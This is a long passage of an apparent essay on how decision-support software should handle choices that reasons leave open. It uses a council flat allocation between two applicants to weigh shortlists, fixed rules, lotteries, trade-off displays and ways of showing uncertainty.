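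In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that software without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied with a comparison to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of these choices is bad, a child who always obeys becomes the person the parents wanted. This is a good argument for leaving Sartre's student to decide for himself. It is a weaker argument for having a housing officer decide who gets the flat, because an officer choosing between two strangers is not shaping his own life. The better reason for involving the officer is that A and B can then demand an explanation from somebody.

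Goodman goes further than Chang and holds that AI should not resolve such choices. His main example is hiring software, where he considers rival definitions of fairness to both sexes to be on a par. One definition requires men and women to be equally likely to get a positive outcome, and another requires the software not to use an applicant's sex at all. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common fairness conditions cannot, in general, all hold at once.

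The proof shows that the designer must give something up, but it does not establish parity, because one sacrifice could still be clearly worse than another. Goodman's remedy is also less restrictive than his talk of limits suggests. He holds that people must make the commitment to a definition, but he allows that software can then implement it. Such software could process thousands of applications.

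Wang objects that handing the choice to a person is often too slow or defeats the purpose of the system. An automated car might face many hard choices on one journey, and returning each one to the driver would be dangerous. He thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and of some medical and military systems. He also notes that people have long relied on ordinary programs that cannot recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why newer systems must. Part of the explanation, he says, is that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised.

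Wang is mainly concerned with systems that decide alone. A decision-support system by definition has a person available, and a flat can stay empty for another day. But his objection still applies when there are many cases. If one officer has 150 hours a month for 400 underdetermined cases, each case gets about 22 minutes, and the officer may start approving whichever name comes first.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good for machines to leave nobody fully responsible, because people often face tragic choices in which no option satisfies every moral demand. A doctor who regularly has to choose between two patients might well welcome handing that choice to a machine. The relief would be only partial, though, since whoever decided to let the machine choose is responsible for that decision.

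### Precisification and commitment

The committee that receives the shortlist still has to choose. Philosophers describe two ways of settling such a choice other than by picking arbitrarily.

Precisification makes a vague term more exact. Suppose the council's policy gives the flat to the applicant with "the strongest claim", and that this phrase is vague about how much need counts. The council could stipulate a weight of 0.55 on need, and A would win by 0.675 to 0.635. The council would have learned nothing about A or B, and a weight of 0.45 would have been just as reasonable. Chang agrees that people may tighten a vague concept arbitrarily, but she denies that hard choices are vague, so in her view the stipulation would leave the real comparison between A and B unsettled.

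Chang's own answer is commitment, in which a person puts herself behind some feature of an option and so creates a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of someone choosing between accounting, which is more secure, and music, which she would enjoy more. If she commits to being a person who puts artistic pleasure ahead of security, she has more reason to become a musician. Kozlovski compares people in ordinary choices to detectives, who look for the right answer, and people in hard choices to authors. He thinks groups can commit too, and one of his examples is the same problem the council faces, whether a society should give priority to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

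On Chang's account, a commitment can settle a choice only when the other reasons are on a par, so people cannot use commitments to invent reasons for anything they like. The council could not justify giving D the flat by committing to it. A more serious difficulty arises when the choice affects someone other than the person who commits. In Chang's example, as Cheng reports it in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a person commits to Harry and thereby makes him the best partner for her. Tom and Dick may be disappointed, but they had no claim on her. Because B does have a claim on the flat, a housing officer's private commitment to need gives B no reason to accept the result. A commitment by the council could give B such a reason, provided that people who answer to the residents made it publicly before they knew who would apply.

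Either method could put the same 0.55 into the software, but the council would explain the number differently. After precisification, it could tell B only that it had to draw a line somewhere, whereas after a commitment it could say that it has decided to stand for housing people in the greatest need. A council that had made this commitment would also have more to explain if it switched to prioritizing benefit a month later.

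Software can easily pick a precise weight, but if it picks at random, it is drawing lots between the applicants, with odds that depend on how the designer spread the probabilities over the range. Wang doubts that software can do anything like committing. He says that an agent resolves a hard choice only if deliberation changes the agent, taking it from having no preference to having one. Some AI systems modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes. No known technology lets an AI system revise its objectives as people do. Until one does, a machine without a verdict can defer to a person or pick arbitrarily.

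Wang presents this as a fact about current technology, not a proof, and he is unsure whether anyone should try to change it. A system that revised its own objectives could adopt ones that people do not share, and its decisions would be harder to explain. The main benefit he sees depends on whether AI systems can be accountable for what they do, which most philosophers seem to doubt. A decision-support system doesn't need to be able to commit, since its user can.

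A prediction cannot replace a commitment either. In Cheng's report, Chang accepts that machines can predict how people would commit, but warns that the values of machines and people will diverge if nobody makes the commitments. Suppose a program predicts with 95% confidence that Sartre's student will commit to the Free French. The student would learn something about himself, but the prediction would not be a reason to go.

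### Naming one applicant

If the council wants a name from the software, the least restrictive way to provide one is a recommendation that discloses its weighting. The message might read, "A comes first if need counts for 55%. B comes first if need counts for less than half, which the council considers equally reasonable." The second sentence is essential because the 55% alone looks like a finding. This output suits a user who has little time and can easily reverse the decision, such as someone choosing a holiday. The drawback is that the name is more noticeable than the caveat, so whoever sets the default weight can influence many decisions without formally making any.

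A rule fixed in advance takes the choice away from the officer. For example, the council might decide in January that whenever the software cannot rank the leading applicants, the one in greatest need gets the flat. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, and applicants can read it and object before it affects them. It also partly reconciles Goodman and Wang, because people make the commitment once and a machine can apply it at any speed.

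Such a rule differs from a single-score method because the software applies it only after finding that no option wins. If A's expected benefit fell to 0.15, B would lead at every permissible weight and would get the flat despite needing it less.

Such a rule is rigid. The councillors who made it could not foresee every pair of applicants, and the same kind of person will lose every time. The content of the rule also needs care. Suppose the council favours whoever has waited longest. If waiting is a moral reason, the software should already have weighed it with the other values, and if it isn't, the rule is no better than an arbitrary tie-break.

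### Drawing lots

Chang writes that in hard choices "it is never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". By "intrinsically" she means because of how the options relate to one another, rather than for an outside reason such as saving time. She thinks flipping a coin is always intrinsically permissible when people are uncertain, when the options are incomparable, or when it is indeterminate which is better. Her prohibition therefore applies only if the options are on a par. If Raz is right that underdetermined options are incomparable, or Broome is right that "better" is vague, then the council may flip a coin on Chang's view.

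The case for a lottery is strongest when several people have claims to something they cannot share. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires random selection. *Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, sets out the general theory of fairness that Broome later developed. In this theory, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them, and not merely because giving it would be beneficial. Fairness requires that equal claims be treated equally, and it is a separate requirement that claims be satisfied. If two people have equal claims to one flat, leaving it empty would be perfectly fair but very wasteful. A lottery is second best in fairness, because only one person gets the flat but both have the same chance of getting it.

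*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) explains that when claims differ in strength, Broome wants the chances to differ in proportion. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but he thinks the rescuer should still save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

Proportional chances seem to require exact strengths, which underdetermined claims lack. The council can tolerate this in practice because a lottery makes the exact weight on need matter much less than a single-score method does. If the council treats the totals as strengths, A's chance against B is 47% when the weight is 0.4 and 53% when it is 0.6, so an even draw is close to both. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises A's chance in a proportional lottery from 49.7% to 50.3%, whereas under a single-score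 method A goes from certain to lose to certain to win.

This does not refute Chang, who could call the council's duty to treat both applicants fairly an extrinsic reason for drawing lots. But her principle is then no objection to a fair lottery for the flat. It applies more directly to personal choices, in which no claimants are competing for a scarce good. Wang thinks that a coin toss is unfitting for Sartre's student but entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. He seems right about the holiday. Chang told Cherwell that people can also "drift" into an option without committing to it, though she thinks that would be a shame. Drifters at least take an option for the good in it rather than leaving the selection to chance, but it is hard to see why that difference should make it wrong to toss a coin over a weekend away.

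In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson apply Broome's theory to software. They imagine two patients who need the same kidney and have survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Always choosing the first would deny the second any chance because of a tiny difference in the strength of their claims. Such predictions are also often uncertain, so the difference may not be real. But the philosopher Brad Hooker had objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. Jain and colleagues accept this for patients with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, because a win for the second would be very unfair to the first. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives the resource outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the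 cut-off.

They tested the idea on Swiss data about unemployed people, using models that predict who will still be out of work after a year. When they selected the quarter of people with the highest predictions, on average about 63% of those selected stayed unemployed that long. Drawing lots for half of the places, among the people closest to the cut-off, reduced this measure by only 0.8%. Lots can therefore make selection only slightly less accurate when predictions are poor. The people near the cut-off may not have had underdetermined claims, though, since better data might have made it possible to rank them.

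When a choice is underdetermined, the council can use a natural limit for a partial lottery and include only the applicants who come first under at least one permissible weighting. Here, those are A and B. A proportional lottery among all four, with equal weights on need and benefit, would give D a 24% chance and C a 17% chance, although A is better than C on both values.

Drawing lots also has drawbacks. The losers learn only that they were unlucky, and the council gives up the chance to commit to anything. The public may also object. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, notes the outcry when Brighton and Hove used a lottery to allocate school places. He defends lotteries because they exclude unjust influences, which an officer's discretion may not. Jain and colleagues likewise warn against treating the natural inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because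 social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. They would not use lots in criminal justice, where a court must assess each defendant separately.

### When similar choices recur

Suppose the council first offers the flat to A. An officer then reopens the file, sees that neither A nor B wins, and moves the offer to B. Next, a new applicant, A-minus, joins the list with the same scores as A, except that need is 0.88 instead of 0.90. The officer uses the software to compare A-minus with B. B leads by 0.68 to 0.59 at one end of the range, and A-minus leads by 0.69 to 0.62 at the other, so again neither wins. The officer moves the offer to A-minus.

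Neither move went against a verdict on the pair being compared, yet the council has ended up worse off than it began. A is still waiting, is in greater need than A-minus, and would benefit just as much from the flat, so A has the stronger claim at every permissible weight. Chang defends the freedom to change direction for a person living her own life, but that defence would not console A.

Comparing all three applicants together would have prevented this, because A beats A-minus throughout the range. That works only if A is still on the list, so the software needs to keep a record of applicants the officer has passed over. It should warn the officer before an offer goes to anyone with a weaker claim than an earlier applicant who is still available. The council could also adopt a simpler rule of moving an offer only to an applicant with a stronger claim at every permissible weight. The offer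 would then have stayed with A. This rule gives a large advantage to whoever gets the first offer, so the council should choose that person by a fair method.

If A has found a home elsewhere, the memory should not count against A-minus. Only two people now want the flat, and A-minus could reasonably complain if the council turned them down because of someone who no longer needs it.

Memory also matters when the council allocates many flats. Suppose that in March the committee puts need first and houses somebody like A, and in June it puts benefit first and houses somebody like B. The unsuccessful applicant in June has the same scores as the successful one in March and asks why the council treated them differently. It is true that both choices were permissible, but that does not explain the difference in treatment.

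Goodman says that inconsistency is "a mark of agency" rather than irrationality. That is plausible for someone who orders apple pie one day and lemon sorbet the next, since nobody else has a complaint. But the council's decisions affect different people, and on Broome's theory, fairness depends on how each person's treatment compares with others'. The council can treat like cases alike by always using the same weighting, which gives similar applicants similar results, or by always holding the same lottery, which gives them similar chances. If it wants to change its weighting, it should announce the reason and the date, and apply the change to everyone from then on.

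A constant weighting can make the same person lose every time, and a lottery makes this less likely. If someone like A competes for five flats in a row, each time against a newcomer like B, and the weight on need is always 0.45, A loses all five. With an even draw for each flat, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Jain and colleagues worry about a similar pattern across institutions, since over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. In some of their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced by over 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected, while expected utility fell by only about 2%. A council could also give extra chances to people who have lost earlier draws, but it would then be treating past bad luck as a claim to housing and should say so in its policy.

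### Matching the output to the choice

The software could combine these outputs by sending a shortlist to the committee on Monday and drawing lots on Friday if the committee has not decided. For a single flat, this seems better than any one output, because the committee has time to commit and B gets a fair chance if the committee doesn't. A council that allocates hundreds of flats a year would do better with a published rule or a regular lottery.

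| Output | Stakes | Time available | Number of cases | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | High, with scores that may be misleading | Enough to investigate | Few | People whom a faulty shortlist could leave out |
| Hand over a shortlist | High | Hours or longer | Few enough for someone to consider each one properly | The user, or other people to whom the user has to answer |
| Recommend one option and disclose the weighting | Low, with a decision that is easy to reverse | Minutes | Few or many | Mainly the user, who can ignore the advice |
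| Draw lots | Low or high | Little, once the procedure is in place | Few or many | Several people with claims to something scarce that they cannot share |
| Apply a rule fixed in advance | Any level that the people who made the rule considered | Seconds or less | Many | People who could read the rule and challenge it beforehand |

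## Showing the options and what each gives up

If the council's software produces a shortlist, the screen should show the housing officer that A and B remain and why the software removed C and D. It should also show what the council would gain and lose by choosing A over B, without suggesting that either is better.

Many systems would show her a ranked list instead. With a weight of 0.51 on need, the list would be:

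1. A, 0.655
2. B, 0.647
3. D, 0.519
4. C, 0.377

The officer will probably offer the flat to A. She can't tell from the list that a weight of 0.49 would put B first, or that the council considers that weight just as reasonable. A's leads over B and C both appear only as differences between numbers, so she also can't tell that only the lead over B depends on the weight.

A comparison table can show this. Suppose that the scores reflect the following circumstances.

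| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the flat | Sleeps in a car and has no other offer (need 0.90) | Has a bed in a hostel (need 0.50) |
| With the flat | Has a safe home, but the staff can help with only part of A's illness (benefit 0.40) | Has a home and the addiction treatment in which the staff specialise (benefit 0.80) |
| What the council gives up by choosing this applicant | A larger improvement in somebody's life | Housing the person who would be worse off without the flat |
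| When this applicant comes first | Need counts for more than benefit | Benefit counts for more than need |
| What would settle the choice for this applicant | A support worker trained in A's illness (benefit 0.55 or more) | Losing the hostel bed (need 0.65 or more) |

A note under the table can explain that C was removed because it scores below both A and B on need and on benefit, and D because it ranks below B under every weighting the council considers reasonable. The table has no row for totals because a total requires a weight, and the officer would look at the total first.

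A letter can do the same in two sentences: "If A gets the flat, it goes to the person who would be worse off without it, but it improves its tenant's life less. If B gets the flat, it improves its tenant's life more, but it does not go to the person who would be worse off without it." Each sentence states a gain and then a loss, in matching words. The letter could also truthfully say that A will go on sleeping in a car if B gets the flat, but that would steer the reader towards A unless the letter described B's loss just as vividly.

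### Trade-off curves

A table works for comparing two applicants, but not hundreds of policies. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) compares seven schemes for deciding how a patient's location should affect access to a donated liver. Some divide the United States into districts, and others draw circles around the donor hospital. Two reduce the patient's medical urgency score by a penalty for distance, and one of these rounds the distance to the nearest 50 nautical miles so that a trivial difference in location does not decide who gets the liver.

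The researchers ran each policy 20 times on national records from 2010 and 2011. They recorded deaths before and after transplant, the distance and time that organs travelled, the share flown, and how sick patients were when they received a liver. They also broke down deaths and transplants by age, gender, race and region. The resulting curves show which policies are Pareto-optimal. According to Wang, the study left policy-makers to choose among them.

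A team with some of the same members later drew curves for lung allocation that directly influenced national policy. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe a committee that had to decide how much weight to give "placement efficiency", which favours patients close to the donor. The team simulated 10,000 sets of weights and trained simple models to predict the results. Then, for each limit on the median distance that lungs travel, it searched for the policy with the fewest deaths on the waiting list.

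On the resulting chart, deaths fall quickly at first as the distance rises, then level off. The team placed the point of diminishing returns at a weight of about 10% on placement efficiency, where the median distance is about 175 nautical miles. The committee adopted that weight. The new lung policy prevented 62 waiting-list deaths a year in the team's simulations and 87 in independent simulations.

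Committee members could therefore argue about deaths and miles instead of debating weights, which Papalexopoulos and colleagues call "mixing apples & oranges." This is an improvement because most people have a better idea of how much a death matters than of how much a ten-point weight matters.

A bend in a curve can also be a good reason to choose the policy at that point. Suppose every ten extra miles prevent eight deaths up to the bend, but only one death beyond it. A member who would accept two extra miles to prevent a death and a member who would accept nine should both choose the policy at the bend, even though they weigh miles against deaths differently. Only someone who would accept fewer than 1.25 miles, or more than ten, should choose differently.

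The bend settles the choice if every permissible rate lies between those limits, and the committee has to establish that separately. Accepting twenty extra miles to prevent a death seems reasonable, unless longer journeys do harm that the chart leaves out. If a curve bends gradually, where it appears to flatten also depends partly on how the designer scales the axes.

The lung chart plots only deaths against distance, but the simulations produced 47 outcomes. Every policy on the chart gave children a fixed weight of 20%, gave equal weight to urgency and survival after transplant, and avoided increasing the disparities between blood types and between height groups. Those limits may all be sensible, but they are also moral decisions, and the chart does not show the policies they rule out. In the independent simulations, transplant rates rose for children and fell for candidates aged 65 or over.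 A 70-year-old would not learn about that loss from the chart. A good display would include a list, beside the curve, of the groups that gain and lose most.

A curve also covers only the policies that someone simulated, so a policy can look best because a better one was left out. One of the seven liver schemes, Acuity Circles, later became national policy. Raghavan, a researcher quoted in Maryland Today's *Study suggests fixes for persistent geographic inequity in liver transplants*, criticises it as inefficient and recommends equalising the ratio of organ supply to demand across transplant centres. One of the seven schemes adjusts the size of its circles to the number of candidates nearby, but none targets that ratio directly, so the curve does not show how Raghavan's proposal would compare.

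### Patient decision aids

Researchers have tested displays of options most thoroughly in medicine. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out a health decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out what matters to her. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pools 209 randomised trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

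| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more people | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 75% more people | 21 |
| Feeling unclear about one's own values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people | 21 |
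| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |
| Length of a consultation in which the clinician uses the aid | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |

The reviewers rate the evidence as moderately certain for whether choices fit patients' values, and as highly certain for knowledge, risk, clarity about values, passivity and regret. The result for regret is encouraging, because seeing exactly what they were giving up might have made patients regret it more.

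The trials tested whole decision aids, so we cannot tell from them how much a comparison table contributes. Patients who receive better information will know more however the booklet arranges it. For 161 of the trials, the reviewers could not tell whether the group participants were in had been adequately concealed, and 34 trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The reviewers also ask for more research on costs and on whether patients keep to the option they chose. The most important limitation for the council is that a patient is choosing for herself, whereas the housing officer is choosing between two other people.

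Many aids include an exercise that helps patients clarify their values. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, call an exercise explicit if the patient has to do something, such as divide a fixed number of points among the features of a treatment, rank them, list pros and cons, or identify with one of several characters who faced the same decision. An implicit method only describes the options or encourages the patient to think. Their meta-analysis covers 33 articles on trials of 43 explicit methods. Compared with implicit methods or none, explicit exercises reduced the share of patients who chose against their own values by four percentage points (confidence interval two to six). They also slightly reduced patients' sense of conflict about the decision.

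The exercises that most often led to choices matching patients' values used multicriteria decision analysis. The patient rates how much each feature matters, and a model calculates which treatment best fits those ratings. This method usually gives each treatment a single score, so the finding seems to favour the approach that fails when reasons do not settle the choice.

Part of the advantage may come from the measure. To count a choice as contrary to a patient's values, a trial needs a rule for deciding which treatment those values support. If the rule resembles the formula in the exercise, patients who follow the exercise's answer will automatically look consistent. The measure also works badly for a patient who thinks two ways of weighing pain against extra years are equally reasonable. Both treatments fit her values, but a rule that allows only one answer would count choosing one of them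 as a mistake.

Witteman and colleagues recommend that aids include an explicit exercise, and the trials support this for patients whose values favour an option. For patients whose values do not, a designer could keep the exercise but change what it displays. The aid could try a range of ratings that the patient accepts and report, for example, that surgery fits best if she gives more weight to a longer life, and medication if she gives more weight to avoiding pain. The meta-analysis provides no guidance on layout, because it excluded trials that varied only the content or presentation of the information.

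### Even swaps

In 1998, John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published "even swaps", a method for comparing options without assigning general weights. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. The first costs £900 a month and is 40 minutes from work, and the second costs £1,000 and is 20 minutes away. She asks how much extra rent would exactly cancel out the benefit of cutting the first flat's journey to 20 minutes. If her answer is £70, the first flat is as good as an imaginary one that costs £970 and is 20 minutes from work. The imaginary flat is cheaper than the second and just as close, so she should rent the first.

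If there are more values, she repeats the step. Each swap makes the options equal on one value, which she can then ignore. She stops when one option is at least as good as the others on every remaining value. The questions are about specific amounts of money and time, so her answers do not depend on a rating scale. She can also see where she made each trade-off and change it.

The method requires an exact exchange, which an underdetermined choice does not provide. The renter may be sure that the shorter journey is worth £60 and not worth £150, but have no definite view about the amounts between. The imaginary flat's rent could then be anything from £960 to £1,050, and the second flat's rent of £1,000 falls inside that range.

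She can still use the method if she asks for those two limits instead of one exact figure. If the second flat cost £950, it would be better than the first, because even at £960 the imaginary flat would clearly be better than the first. If the second flat cost £1,060, the first would be better. At £1,000, the software should show her that her answers do not settle the choice.

The council can treat A and B in the same way. The officer imagines reducing A's need score from 0.90 to 0.50, to match B's, and asks how much extra benefit would make up for the reduction. The answer is 0.27 if need has a weight of 0.4 and 0.60 if it has a weight of 0.6, so A's benefit would rise to between 0.67 and 1.00. B's benefit of 0.80 falls within that range, so neither applicant wins, as the software had already found. The officer may find the reason easier to understand in this form.

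### How presentation moves choices

A careful table can still influence the officer through features that have nothing to do with A or B, such as the order of the columns. Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names on its ballots, so the same candidate appears first in some precincts and lower down in others. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick used this rotation in a 1998 study of 118 races from the 1992 elections. They found order effects in nearly half of the races, and on average candidates gained 2.5 percentage points from being listed first.

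Defaults can have much larger effects. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default. If the council's form already has A's name in the box for the offer, the officer may leave it there just because it was already filled in.

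Adding an option can make people avoid choosing. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir reported in 1995 that the share of family doctors who started a patient on a new drug was 19 percentage points lower when two suitable drugs were available than when there was only one. But a long list is not always harmful. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on the number of options and found an average effect of almost zero. The doctors may have held back because they had no clear reason to prefer either drug. The officer has the same problem, and she may respond by leaving the flat empty.

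Options that nobody should choose can also affect the result. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choose one of two options more often when a decoy is added that is worse than that option but not worse than the other. A-minus, the applicant with slightly less need than A, would be such a decoy. A clearly has a stronger claim than A-minus but B does not, so an officer who sees all three may start to favour A.

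Applicant D could have the opposite effect. B's scores for need and benefit both lie between A's and D's, so with D on the screen, B looks like a compromise. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the options included a third, expensive camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one and only 22% chose the cheap one.

Later work limits how far these findings apply. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that decoys work mainly when people see the options' qualities as numbers, and seldom when they see pictures or try the products. The council's software displays numbers, so decoys could still sway its users. Replacing the numbers with a graph may not help. In 2017, Evanthia Dimara and colleagues partly reproduced the decoy effect with a numerical table and found similar effects with scatterplots.

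In 2018, Dimara and colleagues compared three displays for choosing a holiday package: a table, a grid of scatterplots, and a chart that drew each package as a line crossing one axis per feature. The displays performed about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with the table. A table is therefore the sensible choice for comparing two applicants, though the result may not extend to hundreds of transplant policies.

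Some reported effects have not held up when retested. In 1993, Shafir reported that people tended to pick the parent with the more extreme strengths and weaknesses both when he asked who should get custody and when he asked who should be denied it. That result would worry a designer who wants to describe what each option gives up. But when other researchers repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people in 2021, they found no consistent effect.

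### When reasons leave the choice open

When neither A nor B is the better applicant, even a slight influence from a badly placed column may change the decision, because it doesn't have to outweigh a clear difference between them. The influence is also harder to notice, because the officer can give true and respectable reasons for choosing either one.

The evidence is consistent with this but indirect. Miller and Krosnick found larger order effects in races with little publicity and no party labels. Boerstler and colleagues changed the order of the patients and their attributes between sessions of their kidney survey. People almost never changed their answers in obvious cases, so the new order can have had little effect there. They sometimes changed their answers in contested cases, and the new order may have contributed, but we can't tell from the survey how many of those answers would have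 changed anyway.

Neither study tests the claim about underdetermination. Voters in an obscure race usually lack information, and respondents in the kidney study who waver may think two patients have equal claims. A direct test would start with the small-improvement question, to separate underdetermined choices from ties and from choices where facts are missing, and would then vary the display within each group.

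Presentation effects can matter even when the officer ends up with a permissible choice either way. If B loses the flat because B's column was on the right, B has been through an unannounced lottery with unknown odds. Such effects are largely harmless when the choice is between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The software can randomise which applicant appears on the left and record the order. Over many flats this prevents the layout from favouring one kind of applicant, but the layout can still influence any single decision. Randomising also makes the screen slower to use, and two officers who discuss "the one on the left" may be talking about different people.

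Removing defaults is simple. The offer box stays blank until the officer enters a name, and the software does not preselect or highlight anyone. This slows decisions, and an officer who finds the choice hard may never fill in the box. A lottery held if the officer misses a deadline would settle those cases.

The best measure against decoys is to take the excluded applicants off the main screen. In a 2019 experiment with scatterplots, Dimara and colleagues found that highlighting the best options weakened the decoy effect, but letting people remove the inferior options from view weakened it much more. But an officer who never sees D cannot notice that D's need score is out of date. The software should therefore list the excluded applicants and the reasons for removing them on a second page, which the officer should check for errors before she compares A and B.

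Asking the officer to think harder is less reliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements even when they were encouraged to reflect. The officer could still write down, before she decides, what she would tell the applicant who does not get the flat. This would at least show whether she understands what the council is giving up. If each explanation takes five minutes, 400 cases a month would add more than 33 hours of work, so a busy council might require one only when the unsuccessful applicant has no other home.

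## Showing uncertainty about facts and about values

The table comparing A and B relies on exact scores, but an assessor can rarely say exactly how much a home will help someone. Suppose B's benefit depends on how well the addiction treatment works, and the assessor knows only that this benefit is between 0.70 and 0.90. A's scores stay the same, and the council still accepts any weight on need from 0.4 to 0.6.

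| Weight on need | A's total | B's total if benefit is 0.70 | B's total if benefit is 0.90 | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | A |

B leads at 0.4 even if the treatment works poorly, and A leads at 0.6 even if the treatment works well. The council could pay for a second assessment, learn B's exact benefit and still have no winner. Exact forecasts would not help Wang's version of Sartre's student choose either.

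A single confidence figure would hide this. If the software treats every combination of weight and benefit in these ranges as equally likely, A comes first in 51% of them. An officer who reads "A, 51% confidence" will probably ask for more evidence. Now suppose the council accepted only a weight of 0.5. A would total 0.65 and B between 0.60 and 0.70, so the figure would be 50%, but learning B's exact benefit would almost certainly settle the choice. The two figures are nearly identical, but more evidence about B is useful only in the second case.

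The software can keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by working through the possible facts before it reports anything.

1. For each value that B's benefit might have, compare the applicants under every permissible weight.
2. If the same applicant wins every time, report the winner.
3. If some values would produce a winner, tell the officer which fact to investigate.
4. If none would, report that this fact cannot settle the choice.

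Here the software reaches step 4. A would win only if B's benefit were below 0.67. At a weight of 0.6, B would need the maximum score of 1 just to tie with A. The display should include the 0.67 threshold, because it lies just outside the assessor's range and assessors can be overconfident.

### Frequencies, ranges and words

Psychologists have compared many ways of presenting factual uncertainty, and one of the best supported is the natural frequency, which counts cases instead of giving percentages. Suppose a screening tool flags tenants who may lose their tenancy. In percentages, 5% of tenants lose it, the tool flags 80% of those, and it also flags 10% of the rest. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a flagged tenant is to lose their tenancy. In frequencies, 50 of 1,000 tenants lose their tenancy, and the tool flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. So 40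 of the 135 flagged tenants, or about 30%, will lose it.

In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 German doctors four problems of this kind about medical tests. The doctors got the right answer in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement, from 4% to 24%. Natural frequencies help, but most people still get the answer wrong, so the software should do the calculation and show the 40 out of 135.

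Words such as "likely" convey probability less reliably than numbers do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines these terms numerically in its reports, but in a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues covering 24 countries, people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

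Designers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear losing users' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty reduces trust in a 2020 paper reporting five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact, such as a statistic about migration, alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. Trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

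In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants managed a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw numerical uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimates produced the best results.

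That last result may not apply to the flat. The road manager had a fixed cost for salt and a fixed penalty for ice, so the probability of ice determined the best decision. The council has no fixed rate for trading need against benefit. An officer who sees weights from 0.4 to 0.6 drawn as an error bar may also assume that the correct weight is probably near the middle. It is therefore better to use error bars only for facts and to describe the permissible weights in a sentence.

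### Prediction sets

A numerical range makes no sense for facts that are categories, such as whether a new tenant might need no support, weekly visits, daily visits or residential care. Software can instead show a prediction set, a list of levels that includes the true one in a stated share of cases, rather than name only the most probable level. The usual technique for producing these sets is conformal prediction.

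1. Take past tenants whose eventual level of support is known, and whose records the model did not learn from.
2. For each of them, note the probability that the model gave to the level they turned out to need.
3. Find a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new tenant, list every level to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If new tenants resemble the past ones, the list will contain the right level about 90% of the time. The less certain the prediction, the longer the list. The 90% is an average over all tenants, so if a fifth of tenants belong to one group, the list could contain the right level for only 70% of that group and 95% of everyone else.

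In a preregistered 2024 trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people labelled images and texts more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. Another 2024 experiment, by Dongping Zhang and colleagues, found no such general advantage. For easy images, the sets were no more helpful than the model's best guess, and sometimes less helpful. They helped somewhat with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. Participants in a 2022 study by Varun Babbar and colleagues reported trusting a model more when it listed several labels instead of one.

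The largest of these experiments, by Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, had 2,751 participants. People who had to choose a label from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any label. The restriction helped because each image had one correct label and the software could usually exclude many of the wrong ones.

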